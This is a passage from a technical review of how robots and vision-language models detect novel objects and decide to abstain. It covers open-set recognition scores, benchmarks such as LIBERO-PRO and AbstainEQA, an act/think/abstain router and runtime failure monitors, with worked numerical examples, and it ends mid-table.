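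They explain the link through calibration. With unlimited data, the usual training loss would make a classifier's probabilities match how often it is right, and a more accurate classifier should come closer to this ideal. Low confidence would then be a better sign of trouble. But calibration concerns inputs from the known classes, so the argument doesn't guarantee low confidence on an object outside them, such as a candle holder.

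Vaze and colleagues then improved the baseline simply by training it better. They trained for longer, altered the training images in more ways and used label smoothing, which keeps the network from aiming at complete certainty. They also replaced the softmax probability with the largest logit:

$$n(x) = -\max_c l_c(x)$$

In the earlier example, softmax gave both the mug and the candle holder 82%. The mug's largest logit was 2.0 and the candle holder's was −3.0, so their new scores are −2.0 and 3.0. With these changes, the baseline set new best results on four of the six standard tests. When ARPL was given the same training improvements, it was hardly any better than the baseline.

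Part of the reported progress in open-set recognition may therefore have been progress in ordinary classification. This could also explain part of Meyer and Drummond's lead, since networks trained with their method also classified known images better than a softmax network on several datasets.

Vaze and colleagues found that a test's difficulty depends much more on how closely the novel classes resemble the known ones than on how many novel classes there are, the measure researchers had often used. Lang (2024), in *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*, arranged novel classes by their distance from the known ones in a tree of categories. Lang uses the term "familiarity trap" for novel classes so close to known ones that a network confuses them with high confidence. The candle holder with a finger loop is such a case, and an average over a thousand assorted classes is a poor measure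 of how a network handles it.

### Missing familiar features

Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, propose that scores based on logits work because they respond to the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. In support, they point out that images of novel classes tend to produce embeddings with a smaller norm (length) and fewer strongly activated features.

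For example, suppose a network trained on mugs and bowls has one feature each for handles, open rims and hollow insides. It has no feature for wax or wicks, because these never helped it tell a mug from a bowl.

| Object | Handle | Open rim | Hollow inside | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug in good light | 5 | 4 | 4 | 7.5 |
| Candle holder | 4 | 2 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Mug in dim light | 2.5 | 2 | 2 | 3.8 |

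If the robot rejects objects with a norm below 6, it rejects the candle holder, although nothing in the network responded to the wax. But it also rejects the dim mug. Any cut-off that rejects the candle holder would do the same, because the dim mug has the smallest norm of the three. The robot could also wrongly reject a mug half hidden behind a cereal box, since the box hides some of the mug's familiar features.

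The opposite error occurs when a picture contains both a familiar and a novel object. Dietterich and Guyer warn that the familiar object keeps the familiarity score high, so the detector may miss the novel one. To avoid this error on a crowded table, a robot would have to score each object separately.

The hypothesis fits the results of Vaze and colleagues. A better classifier probably has stronger features for the known classes, which makes the absence of those features easier to detect. Dietterich and Guyer also discuss whether detecting familiarity is an inevitable consequence of learning features from data. If it is, changing the formula for the score won't enable a network to detect wax. The network would need training that leads it to represent wax, such as training on pictures of many more kinds of object.

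### Likelihoods that favour the wrong pictures

A generative model learns to assign a likelihood to whole images and doesn't need to distinguish between classes, so it might avoid this problem if it gave unfamiliar images low likelihoods. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) reported that models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, instead gave higher likelihoods to SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. A threshold that rejects the least likely images would accept the house numbers more readily than the photographs on which the model trained.

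One explanation concerns the spread of the pixel values. Suppose that a model treats each pixel value as an independent normal variable and fits the training images perfectly. If a second set of images has the same average but varies less, its average log-likelihood is higher by

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \frac{\sigma_{i,\text{train}}^2 - \sigma_{i,\text{new}}^2}{\sigma_{i,\text{train}}^2}$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of pixel value $i$. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If the new images have half the spread, each value contributes 0.375, and the total is 1,152. The log-likelihoods of the training images themselves have a standard deviation of only about 39. Practically every new image would therefore look more likely than every training image.

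Real models are more complicated, but the paper proves a similar result for a simplified version of Glow, a model that turns images into simple random numbers through reversible steps. If those steps don't change volume and the density of the random numbers has a suitable single-peaked shape, the model will assign higher likelihoods to images of house numbers than to the photographs for any setting of its parameters, so more training wouldn't fix the problem.

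The paper also suggests that the models it tested captured low-level statistics of the images rather than their content. A robot with such a model might accept a plain white candle holder as familiar because it has little texture. Haze or a dirty lens could raise the likelihood the model assigns to an image by lowering its contrast, so background shift can hide novelty as well as cause false alarms.

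The failure applies to likelihood used alone. The paper notes that other researchers had detected novel images by using different measures or changing the training. A typicality test, which also rejects images whose likelihood is too high, would catch the new images in the example above. The paper leaves open whether the problem lies in the models or in likelihood itself when there are many dimensions. Le Lan and Dinh's proof that even an exact density can mislead supports the second explanation.

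### Tests that also change the known classes

A test can account for background shift by including altered images of known classes and treating them as known. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* used this design, which penalizes a detector for rejecting a known object whose appearance has changed. The effect on the ROC-AUC can be large. Suppose novelty scores average 0 for ordinary mugs, 2 for dimly lit mugs and 3 for candle holders, an unknown class, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The ROC-AUC is 0.98 if all the mugs in the test are ordinary, but 0.87 if half are dimly lit.

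*Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* measured this effect on photographs of places in its experiments with CoLOR. The known classes were groups of indoor scenes, such as shops and workplaces, and each novel class was a type of outdoor scene. The shift was a change in how often different kinds of room occurred within each known class. Novel scenes made up about 7% of the new images.

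The researchers report the area under the precision-recall curve as well as the ROC-AUC. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of novel inputs that the detector catches. The area averages precision over all levels of recall. When novel inputs are rare, it shows the effect of false alarms more clearly than ROC-AUC does. Random guessing would score about 0.07, the share of scenes that are novel.

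| Method | ROC-AUC without shift | ROC-AUC with shift | Precision-recall area without shift | Precision-recall area with shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARPL with the largest logit | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Domain discriminator | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| ZOC | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| CoLOR | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

Under background shift, the precision of ARPL with the largest logit, the score that Vaze and colleagues recommended, is not much better than guessing. The domain discriminator looks perfect until the known classes shift. Its precision-recall area then falls by nearly half, although its ROC-AUC of 0.91 would still look good. CoLOR loses much less, but like the discriminator it has the advantage of training on unlabelled images from the new setting.

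The shift doesn't affect ZOC because ZOC never trains on the known classes. It relies on CLIP, a network trained on a huge number of captioned images to match pictures with text. CLIP's features also helped the ordinary classifier. Under the shift, the classifier labelled 72% of the known scenes correctly when built on a ResNet trained on ImageNet, and 97% when built on a larger CLIP network.

These gains are hard to interpret. CLIP's training data are not public, so nobody outside the company that built it can check whether it was trained on images of the supposedly novel classes. Vaze and colleagues had a similar problem with a vision transformer that departed from the trend they reported, since its pretraining had included some of the novel classes. Broad pretraining is useful to a robot's owner either way, but a high score on such a test doesn't predict how the robot will handle an object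 that wasn't in CLIP's training data.

CoLOR's advantage was also much smaller on the other two datasets. In CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, the researchers again changed the mix of subtypes. In a set of Amazon reviews, they changed the balance of positive and negative reviews in the known product categories and used a new product category as the novel class. CoLOR's average ROC-AUC was 0.77 on the photographs, against 0.76 for ARPL, and 0.79 on the reviews, against 0.76 for the next best method. It came first in 10 of 25 runs on the photographs and 16 of 30 on the reviews.

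Even the test on places was easier than a new home would be. Outdoor scenes differ from indoor ones in obvious ways, and the shift changed only the proportions of rooms already in the training data, without adding unfamiliar lighting or new types of room.

The researchers think that a classifier more robust to the shift would also have detected novel scenes better. They think CoLOR helps mainly where longer training, label smoothing and similar techniques fail to provide that robustness. This extends the finding of Vaze and colleagues to shifted data, where the accuracy that matters is accuracy in the new setting. A builder who measures accuracy only on laboratory images may choose the wrong network.

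### Objects recorded for robots

Photographs from the internet usually show an object from a flattering angle. Robot datasets contain recordings of a few objects from many angles, which are closer to what a robot sees but give fewer independent examples.

Fontanel and colleagues tested their clustering losses and thresholds, described earlier, on the RGB-D Object dataset of household items. The roughly 7,000 test images show only one physical object from each of 51 classes, so the results for "new mugs" depend on a single mug. The researchers changed the set of known classes five times but used the same test objects each time, so the results may look more certain than they are.

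The usual score for open-world recognition averages the accuracy on known objects with the share of novel objects rejected, so a system that rejects everything gets 50%. Because of this flaw, Fontanel and colleagues added the harmonic mean of the two numbers, which is zero for such a system. Their method averaged about 61% on both measures. Its usual score fell from 67.7% with 11 known classes to 57.3% with 26, so recognizing known objects while rejecting novel ones became harder as the method learned more objects.

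The second robot dataset, CORe50, includes background shift. It contains 50 objects from 10 categories, recorded in 11 sessions under different conditions. The network was trained on eight sessions and tested on the other three. Five categories were known and five were novel.

With rejection switched on, the new method labelled an average of 38.0% of the known objects correctly, compared with 27.2% and 26.3% for two earlier methods. Even 38.0% is poor for a network that had to distinguish between at most five known categories. Fontanel and colleagues found that the two earlier methods rejected most of the known objects, a fault that would make a home robot leave most of the mugs on the table whenever the lighting changed.

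A robot might instead update its idea of a mug as the light changes. In the method of Hajizada, Swaminathan and Sandamirskaya (2024), in *Continual Learning for Autonomous Robots*, each class has one or more prototypes, which are typical embeddings. If a new embedding $x$ is not similar enough to any of them, the robot marks the object as novel and creates a new prototype. Otherwise, the most similar prototype $\mu$ moves towards it:

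$$\mu \leftarrow \mu + \frac{1}{g}\,x$$

The number $g$ starts at 1 and rises by one with each correct prediction, so a prototype with nine correct predictions moves a tenth as far as a new one. If a label shows that a prediction was wrong, the prototype moves away from the embedding and $g$ falls, but never below 1.

On OpenLORIS, a dataset for robot vision, Hajizada and colleagues report 99% accuracy on the original classes. For new classes that the system had found and learned without labels, accuracy was 65% after five examples and 76% after ten. The researchers expect unlabelled updates to let prototypes follow gradual changes in the data. But a sudden change, such as a lamp switching off, could make the robot create new prototypes for familiar mugs. A prototype could also gradually move towards a candle holder that the robot keeps mistaking for a mug.

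### Mars and nuclear sites

In *Don't Blindly Trust Your CNN*, the Oxford researchers Howard, Barrett and Kunze used three image datasets to test novelty detection for robots that explore Mars or survey nuclear sites. Two datasets came from a robotics project for these tasks and contained images from sites where its rovers were tested. The third consisted of crops from images taken by a camera on Mars.

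For the project's images, the system first proposes regions that might contain something of interest. A separate network for each known class then gives every region a confidence score. Three novelty measures can overrule these networks:

- A generative model tries to reconstruct the region. The region counts as novel if its loss is high compared with the losses in training.
- A distance measure checks how far the region's embedding lies from its nearest neighbour, with an adjustment for how crowded that part of the embedding is.
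- A correlation measure checks whether the class scores occur in an unusual combination. If rocks and outcrops usually score high together, a region that scores high for rock and plant but low for outcrop is suspicious.

Howard and colleagues combined the measures by imagining a game in which one player chooses a measure and an opponent chooses a region that is hard for it. The first player's best strategy gives the weight of each measure.

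The evaluation counted a novelty alarm as correct if it prevented a wrong label, even if the region belonged to a known class. The results therefore partly measure how well the system detects classification errors.

| Dataset | Share of novelty alarms that were correct | Share of targets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary trial site | 58% | 50% |
| Nuclear site | 66% | 5% |
| Camera on Mars | 47% | 22% |

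In the nuclear test, the system missed 19 of every 20 regions it should have flagged, so the first number alone would make the result look better than it was. At the planetary site, novelty detection raised the average precision for known features from 32% to 37% but lowered recall from 33% to 23%.

The researchers preferred this trade because a rover wastes time and energy when it drives to a misidentified rock. The same trade could be dangerous for a robot near people. In the researchers' examples of objects outside the known classes, the system flagged a pair of cars as novel but missed a person.

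Another pair of examples shows that a network's errors are hard to predict from appearance. Two regions looked very similar, but the classifier labelled only one correctly, and the novelty measures flagged that one and not the other. Howard and colleagues conclude that a detector has to account for the classifier's behaviour as well as its training data.

### Finding the object before judging it

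Most of these tests start with a picture of a single object. A robot looking at a table has to find the objects first, and it can fail silently at this step too. An object detector learns to treat everything outside the labelled boxes in its training images as background. If it treats the candle holder as part of the table, the candle holder never gets a novelty score.

*OOVDet* (2026) says that detecting objects outside a model's vocabulary remains largely unexplored when the model has neither pictures nor reliable words for the missing categories. The paper reports recall improvements of 4.77% to 8.70% over earlier methods for such objects.

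Some systems judge individual pixels instead of boxes, a task called anomaly segmentation. This can give a robot the outline of an obstacle, but it also creates many more chances for false alarms. A 1,920 by 1,080 image has about 2 million pixels. If a system wrongly flagged 1% of the ordinary pixels, they could fill a square of about 144 by 144 pixels. A bright reflection on a wet road would probably produce a single patch like this rather than scattered dots, and a patch is easy to mistake for an object.

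*Language-Guided Open-World Anomaly Segmentation* (2025) uses CLIP to compare parts of the image with the known vocabulary, which avoids the need to choose a threshold. The method gives each anomaly a descriptive name and can add it to the known classes without retraining the network. Earlier systems usually left these steps of open-world recognition to a person. But a name from CLIP can be wrong, and adding it to the known classes could make the error last.

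### Recognition without a list

Miller and colleagues showed that many open-vocabulary models can recognise only objects on a list of labels. Newer models can do without the list. *Unconstrained Open Vocabulary Image Classification* (2024) introduced NOVIC, which converts an image into a CLIP embedding and generates a name for the object. It learned to do this from text alone and covers about 43,000 English nouns. A robot with such a model would no longer have to choose between "mug" and "bowl" when it sees a candle holder.

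NOVIC gives one name to a whole picture, so it can't deal with a crowded table. Allgeuer, Habekost and Wermter (2026), in *Identifying the Unknown*, added a way to find individual objects. Their system, AnomNOVIC, runs on NICOL, a robot with a humanoid upper body that sits at a table. It works as follows:

1. The researchers record 7,500 images of the empty table under different lighting and from different head positions.
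2. A network learns to reconstruct the empty table. During training, the researchers paste pictures of objects into the images, and the network has to remove them and mark where they were.
3. When real objects are on the table, the system looks for places where the camera image differs from the reconstruction or where the network marks an anomaly.
4. The system cuts out each of these places and passes it to NOVIC, which names the object.

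For each pixel, the difference in step 3 is

$$S_r = \min\left(\frac{1}{s_r}\,M\,\lVert \hat{I} - I\rVert_1,\; 1\right)$$

where $I$ is the pixel's colour, $\hat{I}$ is its reconstructed colour and $s_r$ is a fixed scale. $M$ is 1 on the table and 0 elsewhere. A grey or white object may differ too little from the reconstruction, but the network's own marks usually catch it. The reconstruction, in turn, can separate neighbouring objects that the marks merge.

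Allgeuer and colleagues compared AnomNOVIC with YOLOE, a detector that can also work without a list from the user but chooses from a fixed set of 4,585 tags. The first two rows of the table give the average precision for finding and naming objects. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the area the two cover together. The last row gives the accuracy on 48 less common objects, such as a karabiner and an audio amplifier. Each row shows the results for the best version of each system.

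| Test | YOLOE | AnomNOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Plain table | 23.7% | 49.8% |
| Table with familiar extra objects | 34.7% | 57.7% |
| Less common objects | 14.2% | 82.6% |

AnomNOVIC was much better at finding objects than at naming them. When the score didn't count names, its average precision was 91.2% on the plain table and 87.0% on the table with familiar extras. The training images showed these extras as part of the workspace, so the system had to ignore them and find everything else. This part of the test comes closest to separating known things from novel ones.

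AnomNOVIC had an important advantage in this comparison because it had trained on thousands of images of the table used in the test, and YOLOE had not. Some versions of AnomNOVIC also used a vocabulary weighted towards objects likely to appear in that laboratory, although a version without this weighting still reached 80.3% on the less common objects.

Training on the workspace makes novelty much easier to define, because anything absent from the pictures of the empty table, such as a mug or a candle holder, counts as an anomaly. But background shift can now affect the table itself. A new tablecloth or an unfamiliar shadow could look like an object, and the researchers say the system needs training data that covers the normal variation in its surroundings. They also show it working from new viewpoints inside an aircraft fuselage, but give only example images.

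Even a correct name doesn't establish whether the robot can handle the object. NOVIC may correctly label a candle holder when the grasping policy has trained only on mugs and bowls. The robot would still need a record of what its policy has learned to handle, so it would still have to distinguish known from novel inputs when choosing actions. The name can help in other ways, such as letting a planner infer that a candle holder may contain hot wax.

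An incorrect name is harder to deal with, because NOVIC always produces a noun. A builder could reject names to which NOVIC assigns a low probability, but this again requires a threshold. The pictures of less common objects contain about eight objects each, so with an accuracy of 82.6% and independent errors, the system would name every object correctly in about one picture in five.

Open-vocabulary recognition solves the most basic form of the problem, in which a robot has no word for what it sees. The robot must still decide when a name is reliable and when an object is beyond its policy's abilities.

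### What the robot would have done

A stored image shows what was in front of the camera, but usually not whether a particular robot would have handled it successfully. A test on such images therefore can't measure the probability of failure, which the robot's decision depends on.

A test on stored images also can't measure how much a robot loses by responding to an alarm. Suppose a rover loses $C$ on every detour and gains $V$ when the region turns out to be worth visiting. If 58% of alarms are correct, as at the planetary trial site, a detour is worthwhile on average when $V$ is more than 1.7 times $C$. If 47% are correct, as on the Mars images, $V$ has to be more than 2.1 times $C$. The images don't provide a value for $C$ or $V$. A missed person also counts the same as a missed rock in such a test.

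A recording also fixes the camera's path, so a test may underestimate how well a robot that can move to get a better view could recognise an object. The test may instead overestimate this when the recording lacks the blurred or blocked views that the robot's own movements would cause.

Tests on stored images and recordings also leave out how much time a robot has to decide. AnomNOVIC takes about half a second per image without its optional refinement of the boxes, and the Oxford system took about five seconds for most images on a desktop computer. Neither delay affects the scores, but a gripper moving at 20 centimetres per second would travel about 10 centimetres before AnomNOVIC produced a result and about a metre before the Oxford system did.

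## Simulated robots that decide before they start

In a simulator, researchers can start the same scene twice, running the policy in one copy and having the robot refuse in the other. The first copy shows whether refusing prevented a failure or a success, a comparison that stored images can't provide.

Refusing before the start is also the least disruptive way to abstain, since the arm isn't yet holding a full mug. The robot makes one check per episode instead of 600, so a 5% false-alarm rate per check is also 5% per episode.

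### LIBERO and LIBERO-PRO

Many of these tests use LIBERO, a collection of 130 simulated tasks for a robot arm. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, built it to study lifelong learning, in which a robot learns one task after another and should not forget the earlier ones. People steered the simulated arm to record 50 demonstrations of each task. Four groups of ten tasks matter here:

- Spatial: the robot puts a bowl on a plate. There are two identical bowls, and the instruction says where the right one stands.
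- Object: each task involves picking up and placing a different object.
- Goal: the objects and their positions stay the same, but the goal changes.
- Long: each task takes many steps.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, argue that high scores on the LIBERO benchmark are weak evidence of a robot's competence. The test tasks have the same instructions, objects and backgrounds as the training tasks, and the objects' starting positions barely change. A policy can therefore score above 90% by repeating memorised movements. When the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing, the policy still reached for the bottle's usual place and closed the gripper on air. It grasped a can of soup when they put one there instead, and it still fetched the salad dressing when they replaced the instruction with "xxx".

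The LIBERO-PRO test suite changes the objects' appearance or positions, the wording of the instruction, the task, or the surroundings. When object positions changed in the Goal group of tasks, the success rates of the VLA models OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero. A newer model, π0.5, still succeeded 38% of the time.

Moving a bottle is background shift, because the bottle still belongs to a known class. A perfect open-set detector would recognise it and let the robot continue, and these policies would then miss it. Preventing such failures requires information about what the policy can do, as well as which objects are familiar.

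A policy may also fail often on the unaltered tasks. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a later test suite, therefore measures how far each policy's score drops from its score on those tasks.

### One distance for the image and the instruction

Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci (2026), in *Act, Think or Abstain*, add a router to an existing VLA model. The router decides whether the robot should act, reason further or abstain. They tested it with π0 and with SmolVLA, a smaller model. The VLA model stays frozen, meaning that training the router doesn't change it. With SmolVLA, the router works as follows:

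1. Before the arm moves, the model's vision network turns the camera images into 768 numbers. Its language network turns the instruction into 960 numbers without using the images.
2. The router scales the two lists so that neither dominates and joins them into a "fused" embedding of 1,728 numbers.
3. Principal component analysis reduces the embedding to 64 numbers by keeping the directions in which the examples vary most.
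4. A GMM with three components describes the embeddings of successful rollouts. The score is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest component.
5. A small neural network converts the score into probabilities for "Act", "Think" and "Abstain", and the router picks the most probable.

Step 3 makes the GMM much easier to fit, because a covariance matrix has about 1.5 million distinct entries for 1,728 dimensions but 2,080 for 64. But the reduction may discard evidence of novelty. If no object in the examples contains wax, the embeddings may hardly vary in the direction that would reveal wax, so the analysis would drop that direction.

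Scoring the image and the instruction together lets the router detect unusual combinations. Suppose one number describes the image and another the instruction, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the two usually match in successful rollouts, with a correlation of 0.9. A matching pair at (1, 1) then has a Mahalanobis distance of 1.0, while a mismatched pair at (1, −1) has a distance of 4.5. Separate scores would not distinguish the two pairs, because each number is one standard deviation from its mean in both.

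### Making examples of doubt

The router learns from rollouts whose outcomes are known. Successes become examples of Act and failures become examples of Abstain. No rollout is labelled "Think", so Izzo and colleagues create these examples by mixing the embedding of a success with that of a failure:

$$z_{\text{think}} = \lambda z_{\text{success}} + (1-\lambda)z_{\text{failure}}$$

If the success lies at (0, 0), the failure at (10, 0) and $\lambda$ is 0.7, the new example lies at (3, 0). The researchers draw $\lambda$ at random from a Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, which favours values near 0 and 1. About 41% of the mixtures are therefore at least 90% success or 90% failure. These mixtures are almost identical to real examples of Act or Abstain but have a different label.

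A mixture also might not resemble any scene the robot should doubt. Suppose, in two dimensions, that the robot succeeds with mugs centred on (0, 0) and bowls centred on (6, 0), and fails with objects at (12, 0). An equal mixture of a mug and a failure lies at the centre of the bowls, so the router would learn to doubt a scene that the robot handles well. This is less likely in 64 dimensions, but the method does not prevent it.

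When the router chooses Think, the VLA model's vision-language network describes the scene and breaks the task into smaller goals. The system adds this text to the instruction and computes the distance again. The GMM's training data include some examples with added text, so that an instruction doesn't look unfamiliar just because it is longer.

The robot proceeds only if the second decision is Act. A second Think counts as Abstain, because the extra reasoning has not brought the task close enough to past successes. Another round would give the same network the same images, and without a limit the robot might never decide.

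The added text can also make a dangerous task look familiar. If the network describes a candle holder as a mug, the new instruction may move the embedding closer to successful mug tasks, even though the object hasn't changed.

The evidence that Think helps a robot complete its tasks is weak. In an earlier version of the paper, which tested only SmolVLA, the router raised successes on unaltered LIBERO tasks from 90 to 95 out of 120. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

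### Which score works best

Izzo and colleagues compared routers that used different scores. They report the macro F1, here averaged over the three choices.

| Score given to the router | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| GMM distance for the fused embedding | 85.8% |
| Distance to the nearest training example, images only | 73.9% |
| All scores together | 71.4% |
| GMM distance for the instruction only | 54.8% |

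The instruction alone is a poor guide because it is the same whether or not the bottle is in its usual place. Adding scores to the fused distance made the router worse, perhaps because the small network learned accidental patterns in the extra scores. With 5% of the training data, the fused version still reached 83%.

The ranking may depend on how the researchers label their examples. In the earlier version of the paper, they labeled unaltered LIBERO tasks as Act and LIBERO-PRO tasks as Think, whatever the outcome. The best router in that version used a GMM on images alone and scored 84.3%, and the researchers warned that adding language could be harmful. The latest version labels examples by outcome, and the fused distance ranks first.

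The macro F1 also gives the Think class the same weight as the other classes. The collected rollouts include only successes and failures, so the Think cases in this comparison are presumably artificial mixtures too. If so, a high score would show that the router recognises such mixtures, but not that it recognises real tasks where extra reasoning could prevent failure.

The researchers also report better results than SAFE and logpZO, two methods for detecting failures while a robot works. But a router that decides only at the start cannot detect a mug slipping later.

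### What the refusals prevented

Izzo and colleagues tested the router on LIBERO-PRO, which they had kept out of its training. The most severe shifts swapped the positions of objects or changed the task. With SmolVLA, the router abstained in 236 of 240 attempts under these shifts.

SmolVLA without the router succeeded in only 2 of the 240, so a robot that refused every task would have made the right decision 238 times. The test shows that the router recognises these shifts without having trained on them, but it hardly tests whether the router can distinguish feasible tasks from hopeless ones.

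The time savings are easier to interpret. In the earlier version's tests under these shifts, SmolVLA averaged more than 150 seconds per attempt without the router and under nine seconds with it.

Across all conditions and both policies, 641 of 682 abstentions prevented a failure, and the other 41 stopped an attempt that would have succeeded. The robot gave up one success for about every 16 failures it avoided. Excluding the 236 abstentions described above, about 91% prevented a failure, although some of these were on π0's own attempts under severe shift.

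The detector of Zhu and colleagues, described earlier, gave up nearly one success for each failure it avoided. The two ratios aren't directly comparable, because nearly all of SmolVLA's attempts under severe shift failed, which left any detector few successes to give up. In Zhu and colleagues' test, fewer than half of the attempts failed.

### Learning competence from failures

The router's labels come from outcomes, so it learns about the policy's competence as well as novelty. Suppose a robot has trained on thousands of pictures of bowls but always drops them. A novelty detector would accept a bowl because it is familiar. The GMM describes only successful rollouts. Unless the bowl resembled something the robot handles well, it would lie far from those rollouts, and the router could learn to abstain. If the robot has often lifted candle holders successfully, the router can learn to let it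 continue.

Like a novelty score, the router can still miss a failure that looks like a success at the start, such as when the robot drops an ordinary mug in good light.

Outcome labels also depend on how the simulator defines success. When a policy fetches the salad dressing after the instruction "xxx", a simulator that checks only whether the bottle is in the basket would record a success. A router trained on that label would learn to accept a meaningless instruction.

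The need for failed examples is a practical limitation, because a simulated arm can fail thousands of times with little consequence, but a home robot would have to spill drinks or break dishes. Izzo and colleagues supplement the LIBERO tasks with tasks from two collections of Franka robot arm recordings. These recordings show real scenes, which look quite different from simulated ones. If most of the failures come from the recordings, the router could do well partly by distinguishing real images from simulated ones. That would not help it on LIBERO-PRO, where every image is simulated, so the results there are more informative.

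The router decides at the first moment of the episode and reconsiders at most once, after Think. It can't respond if somebody switches off the lamp or moves the mug while the arm is reaching for it. A robot that refuses hopeless tasks at the start would still need another monitor while it works.

### A test on a physical arm

Izzo and colleagues also tested the router on a physical arm, where it handled 34 of 40 trials correctly. If the trials were independent, that result is consistent with a success rate between about 71% and 93%.

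The earlier version of the paper describes a smaller test of ten tasks with the SO-ARM 101, a tabletop arm. The researchers first trained SmolVLA further on about 100 recorded movements. The router let the robot perform all four familiar tasks and refused all three tasks that lay far outside its training. The other three were intermediate tasks, where the decision is hardest. For these, the researchers changed the objects, colours or positions and gave slightly ambiguous instructions. The robot completed two of them and failed the third after the router chose Act.

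These tests show that the method can run on real camera images. They are too small to establish how often it would fail in a home, and they don't test alarms raised during a movement.

### Questions without enough evidence

A robot may also need to abstain when it answers questions. In *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied agents that answer questions about scanned rooms. Some received a recording of a walk through the rooms, and others explored a simulated version.

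The researchers first collected 500 questions for a robot from 50 people who had watched videos of such rooms. Two annotators then tried to answer each question from the video, and a third person settled disagreements. They found that 32.4% had no reliable answer.

That share may be different in a real home. The participants were watching clips rather than living with a robot, and a robot that could open a box or measure a room could answer some of their questions. But the survey suggests that people often ask questions that a robot should not answer immediately.

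Wu and colleagues then built a larger test, AbstainEQA. Annotators wrote 1,636 questions that call for abstention, and the researchers paired them with 1,636 answerable questions from an older test. The table shows how often people and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model tested, abstained when they should have.

| Reason to abstain | Example | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot would have to handle something | What is inside a closed box? | 60.9% | 98.7% |
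| Several things fit the description | What is on the white cabinet, when there are several? | 4.4% | 88.6% |
| The images lack the information | Who put the vase on the table? | 86.3% | 99.1% |
| The question assumes something false | What is the teddy bear made of, when there isn't one? | 39.7% | 94.2% |
| The answer is a matter of taste | Is the painting beautiful? | 15.1% | 75.2% |
| All questions | | 42.8% | 91.2% |

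GPT-5 abstained in 22.2% of the cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 1.0%. GPT-4o classified each response as an abstention or not, and recognised 85% of the abstentions that human judges identified. Correcting for the ones it missed would raise Gemini's rate to about 50% at most, still far below the human rate.

The models date from 2025, but Madhusudhan and Yadav found similar evidence in *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026). The three leading vision-language models they tested rarely abstained under ordinary instructions. These models did abstain when an image or text was missing, but when the evidence was degraded or contradictory, they tried to make sense of it and answered anyway.

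Telling a model that it may abstain doesn't necessarily make it better at deciding when to do so. When Wu and colleagues added a short instruction of this kind, one small model's abstention rate on unanswerable questions rose from 28.6% to 75.9%. But it also refused many answerable questions, and its overall accuracy in deciding when to abstain fell from 60.0% to 59.1%. One exploring agent given more detailed instructions abstained on 99.5% of the unanswerable questions, but only half of its abstentions were correct. Since half of the test questions are unanswerable, this means the agent refused nearly every question.

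Training on examples raised another abstention rate from 26.9% to 83.3%, with few wrong refusals, but the trained models had learned which wording usually goes with an unanswerable question. The rate was the same when the researchers trained with randomly chosen images, and 86.1% when they removed the images altogether. A simple classifier that counted words reached 85.1%. The trained models also gave the same answer about a mirror whether the room contained one mirror or several.

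Failing to recognise an unclear question can also waste a robot's time. An exploring agent reached the right place in 61% of attempts when given unclear questions, compared with 77% when given clear ones. It also processed about 43% more images on average for the unclear questions.

### Familiar scenes that still call for abstention

A novelty score doesn't measure whether an input contains enough evidence for the task. Wu and colleagues give the example of an older person who asks whether the bathroom floor is wet before the robot has visited the bathroom. The images in the robot's memory may show familiar rooms, and the question may be common in the training data. The novelty score would be low, but the robot has no basis for saying the floor is dry.

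The same problem can occur when a robot has to act. In LIBERO's Spatial tasks, the instruction specifies which of two identical bowls to move. If a person says only "put the bowl on the plate", the robot doesn't know which bowl they want, even though both are familiar and it may be able to lift either one easily.

A fused score might catch some of these cases if the shorter instruction is unusual. But if the training data contain many scenes with two bowls and many instructions that mention just "the bowl", neither the scene nor the instruction is new. Even the combination could be common in recordings where the person pointed at a bowl outside the camera's view. The robot would have to check whether the instruction matches exactly one visible object and, if not, ask which bowl the person means.

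## Monitors that watch a robot while it acts

Zhu and colleagues ran 1,400 simulated attempts under seven kinds of distribution shift, and 751 succeeded. Their detector had flagged the starts of 580 of the successful attempts as unfamiliar before the arm moved, so a robot that stopped at every unfamiliar input would have given up 77% of its successes.

By subtraction, 51% of the flagged attempts failed, compared with 21% of the unflagged ones, so the flags still gave some warning of failure. If the robot can only act or stop, stopping at every flag is worthwhile when a stop does less than about half as much harm as a failure. That might be true for a robot carrying boiling water, but probably not for one clearing plastic cups.

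The policy, OpenVLA, converts the first camera image and the instruction into numbers. The detector is a logistic regression that uses these numbers to estimate the probability that the start is unfamiliar. Zhu and colleagues trained it on the disturbed starts and 500 undisturbed ones, and always tested it on a task left out of training. It reached a ROC-AUC of 0.945 and flagged 6% of the undisturbed starts. It detected every moved camera, but only 72.5% of the lighting changes and 61% of the changed layouts.

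Changed layouts also did the least harm, so some of the misses mattered little. A score that compared each start only with undisturbed ones, without training on the shifts, reached a ROC-AUC of 0.818.

### What sixty actions add

Zhu and colleagues' system, VLA-Scope, has a second stage that estimates the risk of failure again after every action, beginning with the tenth. It combines three kinds of input:

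- The kind of shift that the first stage identified, such as a moved camera.
- Fourteen summaries of the commands so far, including their size, how much they change from one action to the next and how often the gripper switches between opening and closing.
- A running average of the policy's internal numbers, compressed to 32 values.

Its ROC-AUC for predicting failure rose from 0.685 after 10 actions to 0.768 after 30 and 0.850 after 60, in attempts of up to 220 actions. Without the internal numbers, it reached only 0.791 after 60 actions. The table compares three ways of using the two stages.

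| Rule | Failures stopped, out of 649 | Successes lost, out of 751 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at every flagged start | 604 | 580 |
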